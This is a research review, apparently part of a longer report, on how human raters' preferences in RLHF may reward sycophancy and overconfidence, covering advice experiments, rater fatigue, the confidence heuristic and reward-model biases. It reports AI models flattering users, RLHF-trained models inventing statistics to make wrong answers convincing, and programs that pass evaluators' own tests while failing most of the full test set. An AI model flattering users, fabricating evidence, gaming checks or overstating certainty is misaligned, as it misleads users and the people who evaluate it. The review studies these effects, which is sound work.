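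### How people rate advice that takes their side

People probably find flattery more tempting when the matter is personal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about quarrels. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

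In two of the experiments, participants read a story from an internet forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the other users. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the quality of the supportive reply 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other.

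In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People rated the supportive version 0.46 points higher for quality (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). They also trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

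Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are not preference labels. A bigger problem is that the critical version in the live chats condemned whatever the person had done, even if she had behaved well. Someone who acted decently and is told she was immoral has good reason to give a low rating. The 0.46-point difference therefore reflects both a liking for approval and a dislike of unfair blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

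In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. They seem to have chosen it more for its company than for the quality of its answers, so a rater asked which answer is more helpful might choose differently.

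The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions in areas such as investment, charitable giving and forecasting. They discussed some of the decisions with a chatbot first. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the person's initial leaning than one against it. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points.

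People rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as sycophantic as people like. The ordinary version was close to the average of 102 other models they tested.

This result shows that more agreement does not always earn a better rating. It can still be consistent with the other experiments, because people may prefer mild support to both criticism and fawning. They may also want different treatment when choosing investments than when describing a quarrel with a friend.

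### Whose prompts the raters judged

In most of these studies, raters judged answers to their own prompts. Self-agreement and courtesy usually lead such raters to prefer the same answer, so the results of those studies can't separate the two effects.

| Study | Who wrote the prompt | What the rater judged |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic's data | The rater, in the role of a user | Two answers |
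| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | The researchers | Two answers |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | The rater | Two answers |
| Prolific | The rater | Two conversations |
| Cheng and colleagues, forum stories | A stranger, whom the rater imagined being | One answer |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | The rater | One conversation |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The rater, about a set problem | One conversation |

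In Anthropic's data, the workers who rated the answers also chatted with the models, but a worker who invented a request for the job may not have held the opinions in it.

The participants had not written the forum stories, but the replies changed their opinions of them. Those who read a supportive reply judged the story writer's behaviour about two points more right, on the seven-point scale, than those who read a critical one. By the time they rated the reply, many of them probably held the opinion it endorsed. Only the test with misconceptions used raters who had no personal stake, and it didn't record what they believed beforehand.

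In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants called the supportive AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. This favours self-agreement, because it suggests that they took the AI's support for sound judgement rather than kindness. But participants who simply enjoyed the support may also have called it fair. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* for not examining how people perceive it. The same criticism applies to the studies of existing labels, in which a language model classified answers as agreeable and nobody asked the raters whether they had noticed the agreement.

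### The size of the preference

Raters probably prefer answers that agree, but only slightly. With other traits held equal, agreement raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% in Anthropic's data. In Prolific's data, a typical difference in sycophancy raised it to about 53%. The two figures use different units, so they aren't directly comparable, but both effects are small. They are averages, and the preference can be much stronger or absent, as the results for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment show.

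Prolific's ratios give a rough estimate for the antibiotics example. Suppose that answer A is one standard deviation ahead on substance, which has a ratio of 1.28 after the same control, and that B is one standard deviation ahead on sycophancy, which has a ratio of 1.12. The odds of A winning are then about 1.28/1.12, or 1.14, so A wins about 53% of the time, compared with 56% if B were no more flattering than A. This assumes that raters recognise A's accuracy as substance.

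The evidence that raters prefer agreement is stronger than the evidence for how much they prefer it. The preference appears in several sets of labels that different organisations gathered from different people, and the experiments on personal advice also support it. Estimates of its size rely on language models to recognise agreement and on statistical controls that may remove too little or too much.

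The evidence is weakest on why raters prefer answers that agree. None of these studies both varied the user's stance and recorded the raters' prior beliefs, so the preference could come from raters sharing the view expressed, from courtesy, or from both.

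## Satisficing and fatigue: what raters do when effort runs out

A rater may also choose the agreeable answer because she barely read the other one. Comparing two answers properly can mean checking several claims in each, and few people would give the hundredth pair of the day as much care as the first. Survey researchers have a theory of how people reduce their effort in such tasks, and some evidence about when they do.

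### Answers that are good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon suggested that people have limited mental resources and try to use as little of them as possible. The psychologist Jon Krosnick built on this idea in 1991 to explain careless survey answers (Oppenheimer, 2009). He called the behaviour satisficing, Simon's word for settling on something good enough.

A respondent who makes a full effort goes through all four steps of answering. A weak satisficer still searches her memory and combines what she finds, but she stops early or considers only what comes easily to mind. A strong satisficer skips both steps and gives an answer that merely looks reasonable. Most signs of satisficing in surveys have a counterpart in a rater's work.

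| Sign in a survey | Form | What a rater might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first acceptable option | Weak | Pick the first answer that seems good, without finishing the second |
| Agreeing with whatever a statement says | Weak | Approve a single answer (a comparison has no statement to agree with) |
| Giving the same answer to a whole grid of questions | Strong | Always click on the left |
| Saying "don't know" to avoid thinking | Strong | Declare a tie, if the interface allows one |
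| Choosing at random | Strong | Click at random |

Speed is another warning sign, since nobody can read two long answers in four seconds.

Krosnick expected satisficing to become more likely as questions get harder, and less likely as respondents' ability and motivation rise. Rounded numbers are one way to test this. Someone asked about her savings may say $5,000 rather than look up the exact figure. According to *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, rounding was more common on harder questions and among respondents with low ability or low motivation. It was less common when people used their records. This fits the theory, although people who check their records are probably more motivated to begin with.

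Applied to ratings, the theory predicts that raters will satisfice most when they compare long, technical answers outside their field late in a session. Wrong answers are also hardest to recognise in these comparisons.

### Longer questionnaires

Motivation should fall as a questionnaire goes on. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested this in a web survey in Croatia. They varied the announced length and the order of the questions, so the same question came early for some people and late for others.

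Announcing a longer survey made people less likely to start it. *Surely Shorter is Better?*, a report on a later experiment, says that 75% of people started the survey when they expected it to take 10 minutes, 65% when they expected 20, and 62% when they expected 30. Near the end of the survey, those who took part skipped more questions, wrote shorter answers to open questions, and varied their answers less within grids, according to Revilla and Hoehne's (2020) summary of the results.

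Making a survey longer doesn't always do much harm. The later experiment, in Austria in 2021, compared the full European Social Survey, which takes about 50 minutes, with a 35-minute version. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports a slight difference in response rates and apparently little else. Perhaps 15 extra minutes are too few to matter, so it would be risky to conclude that a rater can work for hours without getting careless.

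Raters can often stop when they like, which complicates comparing early and late labels. If those who tire fastest leave first, the late labels come from raters who tire more slowly, making fatigue look milder than it is.

### When there is no opinion to consult

Some careless-looking answers come from people who have no opinion to give. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The question he studied most closely was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. The answers to it fitted a simple split, in which some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered as if flipping a coin. Survey researchers call an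 answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain the same instability more charitably. They argue that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer based on whatever comes to mind at the time. Only 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer six months later, but someone who thought of taxes in January and hospitals in July may have meant both answers.

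Ben, the pharmacist, has an opinion about antibiotics, but at the end of a long day he may satisfice, reading one line of each answer and picking the congratulatory answer B without consulting that opinion. Chloe knows nothing about antibiotics, so she has a non-attitude. She may read both answers twice and still have little to go on except their tone. A break or better pay might improve Ben's label, but Chloe would need to look the matter up or be able to abstain.

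Raters may not abstain even when they can. Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment that offered half the workers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall pattern of labels did not change. Perhaps almost everyone had a view, though some may have guessed because they thought a paid worker should know the answer.

### What changes over a session

The best evidence on how labels change as raters label more items comes from a study of hate speech. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues paid 917 American online workers to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, with up to 50 tweets per worker. In 2024, Jacob Beck and several of the same researchers found in the same data that workers were less likely to flag a tweet the later it appeared. Beck calls the effect significant but small in his dissertation, *Improving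 Annotation Quality* (2025).

Fatigue is only one possible cause. After a vicious tweet, a milder insult may no longer have stood out. Workers may also have learned to apply the definition of hate speech more strictly, in which case the later labels would be better. Eckman and colleagues point out that their design could not test these explanations. A long break in the middle might help separate fatigue from learning, because it should restore a tired worker's attention without undoing what she has learned.

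Another result from the same tweets may reflect fatigue. Some workers labeled all their tweets for hate speech and then for offensive language, while others did the reverse. Workers flagged 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they did that pass first and 54.4% when they did it second. Models also predicted the second-pass labels less well, and Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible explanation. But they saw no similar drop for hate speech, which tired workers should also have judged badly.

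These results also don't apply directly to RLHF. A tired worker can overlook hate speech and leave a tweet unflagged, but a rater comparing two answers has to choose one. Fatigue would matter for sycophancy only if it changed which answer she chose.

Direct measurements of fatigue in preference labelling are rare. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, compared three ways of recording a preference. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour among raters who picked the better answer, by 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among those who used sliders to show their support for and opposition to each answer, the method Du proposes. These numbers are hard to interpret because Du doesn't define quality. Each group also had only five raters, so one person who tired quickly could account for much of the difference. Even if the decline is real,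 it could mean that late labels became more random or that they began to favour a particular kind of answer.

### Strain instead of tiredness

Distress, like long hours, could affect a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) discuss this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where a rater's state means her mood, attention and self-regulation while she works, as opposed to lasting traits such as her beliefs or culture. They suggest that people who label abusive content may carry the strain into preference ratings for the same contractor, and that some preference tasks may themselves be distressing.

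Raters who work under the same conditions may all be strained for months, and their preferences may shift in the same direction, so the shifts would not average out. The raters would then agree, and quality checks based on disagreement would not detect the change.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this from sycophancy, because strain could change what a rater rewards whether or not an answer endorses the user's belief. The two could still overlap. Among other things, the researchers propose checking how early and how strongly a trained model's replies validate the user's feelings, and a reply that does so early and strongly may well also endorse the opinion that comes with those feelings.

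So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for auditing public models, but no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less evidence about people who rank answers. An audit of finished models would also leave the cause uncertain, because a model could learn to be effusive from contented raters who like warm answers.

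### Random clicks and cheap cues

A bored rater who clicks at random does much less harm than one who still responds to something in the answers. Suppose that careful raters would choose answer A, which corrects the user about antibiotics, 70% of the time. Suppose also that in 30% of comparisons the rater makes no real effort. If she clicks at random in those cases, A wins

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

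or 64% of the comparisons. Its lead is smaller, but it survives. If she goes by warmth instead and always picks B, A wins only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49

or 49%. B comes out narrowly ahead, even though most raters were careful and most careful raters preferred A.

Random clicking mainly costs money. Oppenheimer explains that haphazard respondents add noise and reduce an experiment's statistical power, so researchers have to recruit more people. Developers can likewise buy more labels, but that would not correct the bias from raters who judge responses by their warmth.

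A rater can notice warmth, length, polish, agreement with the user and a tone of certainty without checking what an answer says. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people under mental strain take shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or wordy.

These cues can point in different directions. In the antibiotics example, B is warmer and agrees with the user, but A sounds more expert, so a tired rater could choose either. Length isn't a dependable cue, since longer answers won slightly less often in Prolific's data. Low effort therefore predicts sycophancy only if tired raters give agreement more weight than the other cues. It predicts overconfidence more directly, because a rater can tell at once that an answer sounds certain, but checking whether the certainty is justified takes the work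 she is trying to avoid.

It is often sensible to rely on cues that take little effort to check, such as clarity, because people who explain something clearly usually understand it. RLHF may weaken that link between clarity and knowledge, because it trains a model to produce whatever raters reward, and the model may learn to sound clear and well informed without being right more often.

### Three minutes for a long story

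Wen and colleagues tested this possibility with two tasks. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

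The same people judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually written two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

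| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of figures covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one of the story experiments, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

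The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The trained models' incorrect programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

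The evaluators worked hard both before and after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But reading 3,700 words takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Difficulty and lack of time can evidently push people towards cues that take little effort to use, even when they are trying hard and have money at stake.

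The experiment doesn't show that hurried raters taught the models to mislead. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the reward for programs came from an automatic test. The experiment also didn't involve sycophancy, since no user had stated a belief for the model to endorse.

### Flaws in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. The software cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model lacked the information it needed for most of the questions, and the reward models received none of the story. The model could do little more than guess and argue for its guess, and the reward models could score only how good the argument sounded. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same answer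 letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full stories and a prompt that told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the stories again, the model was much less accurate, but its accuracy still did not fall during training as it had in the original setup. The missing stories therefore can't fully explain the original result.

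Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the model that wrote programs. About 30% of the programming problems were cut off because they were too long for the software, but the researchers would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but question how much this happens in ordinary RLHF.

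Wen and colleagues replied that RLHF software often cuts texts short. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the first reward model, because people with little time can't check a long source either. However, their paper had not mentioned this and had presented the training as standard practice.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that people approved more wrong answers when the arguments were more convincing, regardless of how the models learned to write them. But Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so they couldn't measure how much the lack of time contributed to these errors. Measuring that would require showing people the same answers under different time limits, such as one, ten and thirty minutes.

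## Deference to confident statements

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Raters can use it even when they have no time to check an answer, and those who do will sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A model trained on their labels could become overconfident.

Psychologists have studied deference to confident statements in people who listen to advisers, witnesses and partners. It isn't on the classic list of questionnaire effects. A survey question about someone's health or politics offers no advice, so the respondent has no confident speaker to trust. Comparing two chatbot answers is much like comparing two advisers, so the research on advice may fit the rater's task better than survey research does. Unlike raters, though, people who take advice usually have to live with the result.

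### When it makes sense to trust confidence

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the heuristic to a theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard anything about the food, she will probably sound surer, and the other does well to defer to her even if she gives no reasons. This works only if people express confidence in proportion to what they know and want the same outcome. A used-car dealer who promises that an old car will last five more years doesn't want the same outcome as the buyer.

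Pulford and colleagues tested the idea with 56 students, who worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the partner couldn't see. On most trials, one composite closely resembled a suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. The students with better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners. In a later experiment, the effect was about as strong by instant message as face to face. Written answers can therefore trigger the heuristic without a steady voice or eye contact.

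A chatbot meets the first condition only if it sounds more certain when it is more likely to be right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

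The wording therefore carried some information, since a rater choosing between a certain and a doubtful answer would usually have done better with the certain one. But answers that included "I'm certain" were still wrong almost half the time, so raters who used this heuristic would also have rewarded a tone that greatly overstated the model's accuracy.

Training may then weaken the link between confidence and knowledge, as it may for clarity. The second condition also becomes doubtful, because training rewards the model for winning the rater's approval, much as a dealer profits from a sale.

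### Advisers and witnesses

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance did rise. The other made more extreme estimates than his record justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser.

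In the third experiment, his confidence affected how many correct calls the students thought he had made, not just how much they enjoyed his manner. A rater who sincerely tries to choose the more accurate answer could similarly pick the more confident one by mistake.

Confidence can also make a speaker less credible once an error is exposed. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007). In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to doubt. They found the sure witness more credible, unless the transcript exposed a mistake about when a thief had left a room, in which case they found the doubtful witness more credible. In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of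 a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they favoured the unconfident one.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from further experiments with witnesses that people assume a speaker's confidence is a sign of accuracy until they learn how well it matches the facts. This suggests the heuristic should be strongest where people never find out who was right.

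Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested that directly in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013). In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guesses. Accurate guesses earned tickets for a $100 lottery. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and was either right every time or wrong every time. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could give up one lottery ticket to find out. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their own guess and the advice.

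| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. When feedback was free, participants followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones and gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest credibility rating. Without feedback, the adviser's confidence affected how readily participants followed the advice, but accuracy did not.

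When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of participants with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An adviser's confidence therefore made errors more persuasive and made people less likely to check them.

A rater's situation is closest to those in the last two rows. She can often look something up, but this takes time, and usually nobody tells her later which answer was right. If the models are anonymous, she can't learn which of them tends to be confidently wrong.

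A few confident errors may also confuse people for some time, even when they get feedback. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one, and they learned after every question whether they had chosen well. In one version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone among the first 20 questions. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, even though Marvin's tone now matched its accuracy. Players who had started with an underconfident Marvin recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players.

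People are also influenced more by another person's confidence when they are unsure of their own answer. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, ran two experiments with 416 Americans, who estimated the number of animals in a picture or predicted state results in the 2020 presidential election. They then saw another participant's estimate and could revise their own. In the first experiment, people who were unsure of their own estimate moved 12 percentage points further towards a confident participant's estimate than towards an unconfident one's. The difference was 5 points among people who were sure of their own estimate. In the second experiment, the difference was 8 points for people who were unsure and 5 points for people who were sure.

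Chloe knows nothing about antibiotics, so she should be more vulnerable than Ben, the pharmacist. But the heuristic would lead her to choose answer B, which contains the compliment, only if it also sounded more confident than the correction.

### Disliking an unsure adviser is not disliking uncertainty

Experiments on confident advisers often mix how sure the adviser seems with how certain the advice itself is. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of these, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, with advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) illustrates the wording with one adviser who says the Chicago Cubs will win, another who says he is not sure but thinks they will,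 and a third who says they have a 57% chance.

Participants rated the adviser who was "not sure" lower. They did not penalize the 57% forecast, and often rated advice that gave a percentage above an unqualified prediction. They also accepted a range of likely scores, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. "Probably" was an exception, since participants rated "will probably win" as worse advice than "will win".

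The preference for approximate percentages over flat predictions was large when people had to choose between two advisers, as a rater chooses between two answers. According to figures quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, 82.4% of people chose the second adviser when he gave a percentage and the first made a flat prediction, and 16.2% chose him when the roles were reversed. In each case, therefore, more than four in five people chose the adviser who gave the percentage.

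Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested the effect of adding a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true figure, to an adviser's numerical forecast. In all but one of their studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results are more compatible with Price and Stone's than they seem. Both advisers in Price and Stone's study gave probabilities, and the students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, participants knew that nobody can be sure who will win a baseball game, so an unqualified prediction may have sounded naive.

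Sports forecasts can reveal only a limited amount about chatbots, because chatbots mostly answer questions that already have an answer. "There is a 57% chance that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania" sounds like ignorance, because anyone could look it up. Rude (2023) predicted in a talk that people would find precise estimates more credible than ranges when the answer is knowable, and ranges more credible when the outcome depends on chance.

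People's reactions to uncertainty may also depend on the reason for it. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and found mixed effects. Most of the harmful ones, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. A chatbot that writes "experts disagree" may therefore lose more credibility than one that gives a margin of error, even when the experts do disagree.

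Choosing more thoughtful raters might not solve the problem. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Both results could be right, because being reflective and enjoying thinking are different traits, but they don't provide a simple rule for choosing raters.

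### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Sharma and colleagues found that people preferred authoritative answers more often in Anthropic's data, but they did not vary the tone themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied it experimentally in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of online workers rated overall quality, a second looked for specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

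Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

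(Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the figures shown.) As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer, so using the workers' judgments to rank the three tones by accuracy would have reversed the correct order.

Workers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they had the means to find these errors but probably lacked the time. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

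The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so each percentage is based on roughly 6 to 15 errors. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their judgements aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they contained fewer errors but does not explain why workers reported more errors in them.

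Raters may defer to confident statements partly because their general impression of an answer affects how they judge its specific qualities. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked the misplaced answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A confident tone may similarly improve raters' general impression of an answer, which then raises their judgement of its accuracy.

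Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Instructions to sound assertive raised quality ratings only slightly, while instructions to sound cautious produced the lowest-rated answers of all.

But besides adding honest doubt, the cautious instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. In Gaertig and Simmons's terms, the models were unsure advisers, and they were often unhelpful. Their low ratings therefore don't show that raters would mark down a good recipe for including a note that the steeping time is uncertain.

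### Words of certainty and words of doubt

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same lopsided pattern in existing preference data. They searched for words of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and words of doubt, such as "maybe", in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Words of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, although they had expected the preferred answers to contain more of them. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones.

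Direct comparisons gave the same ranking. Plain statements, which contain no words of certainty or doubt, won 9% more often than certain ones. Doubtful statements won 8% less often than certain ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Raters therefore showed a dislike of doubt but no preference for certainty over plain wording.

This dislike could be partly reasonable. The comparisons don't control for accuracy, and in Zhou and colleagues' test, answers that expressed doubt were wrong more often than answers that expressed certainty. A rater who always picked the better answer would reject many doubtful ones even without caring about their tone. The title of one of the four datasets also describes it as synthetic, so the labels may not all come from people.

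The same preference was much stronger in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. The average reward was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings expressing certainty, and −1.86 for openings expressing doubt.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings means that the plain one should win

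1 / (1 + e^(−5.89)) = 0.997

or 99.7% of the time. The small difference in the labels corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2. The reward model may have exaggerated what the raters taught it, but the two figures measure different things. The labels compared whole answers that differed in many ways, and a single "maybe" could matter little in a long one. The reward model saw unfinished sentences with almost nothing to judge except the tone. It was also a single model, so others might have reacted less strongly.

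### The same answer with a different number

To keep differences between answers from affecting the results, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used reward models to compare two copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. They took preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line giving the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy had a score from 7 to 10 and the other had a score from 0 to 3.

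The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher stated confidence, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. When Leng and colleagues gave the preferred answer low confidence and the rejected answer high confidence, the models chose the rejected answer much more often than before.

This shows a bias in reward models, which may or may not come from raters. Leng and colleagues note that ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so raters are unlikely to have taught the models directly that a confidence score of 9 is better than a 2. The models may have extended a learned preference against hedging words such as "maybe", or learned to associate confidence with quality from pretraining text.

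The experiment also doesn't show whether the models rewarded the 9 or penalized the 2. Distinguishing the two would require a third copy with no number. If that copy scored as well as the one with the 9, a penalty for low confidence would explain the result.

Leng and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects finished models. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives a hundred battle dates, each with 100% stated confidence, and seventy are right, its error is 30 percentage points. Ordinary RLHF generally made the models more accurate but worse calibrated.

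As one remedy, the researchers retrained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers, and the reverse on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered the calibration error of a small Llama 3 model from Meta by 6.44 points on school mathematics problems and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Asking for confidence scores during training while keeping the old reward model worked less well, which suggests that the reward model was part of the cause. But the retrained reward model learns to reward confidence in whichever answer raters preferred, even if that answer is a persuasive falsehood.

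### Two ways to become overconfident

A preference for certainty should affect a model differently from a dislike of hedges. If raters like certainty, training should add words such as "definitely", whereas a dislike of hedges should remove words such as "probably" and leave plain statements. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest a third possibility, that raters dislike a speaker who seems unsure but accept a numerical estimate.

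| What raters do | What a model might write about a battle it is 70% sure of |
|---|---|
| Like certainty | "It was definitely fought in 1643." |
| Dislike hedges | "It was fought in 1643." |
| Dislike unsure speakers only | "There is about a 70% chance that it was fought in 1643." |

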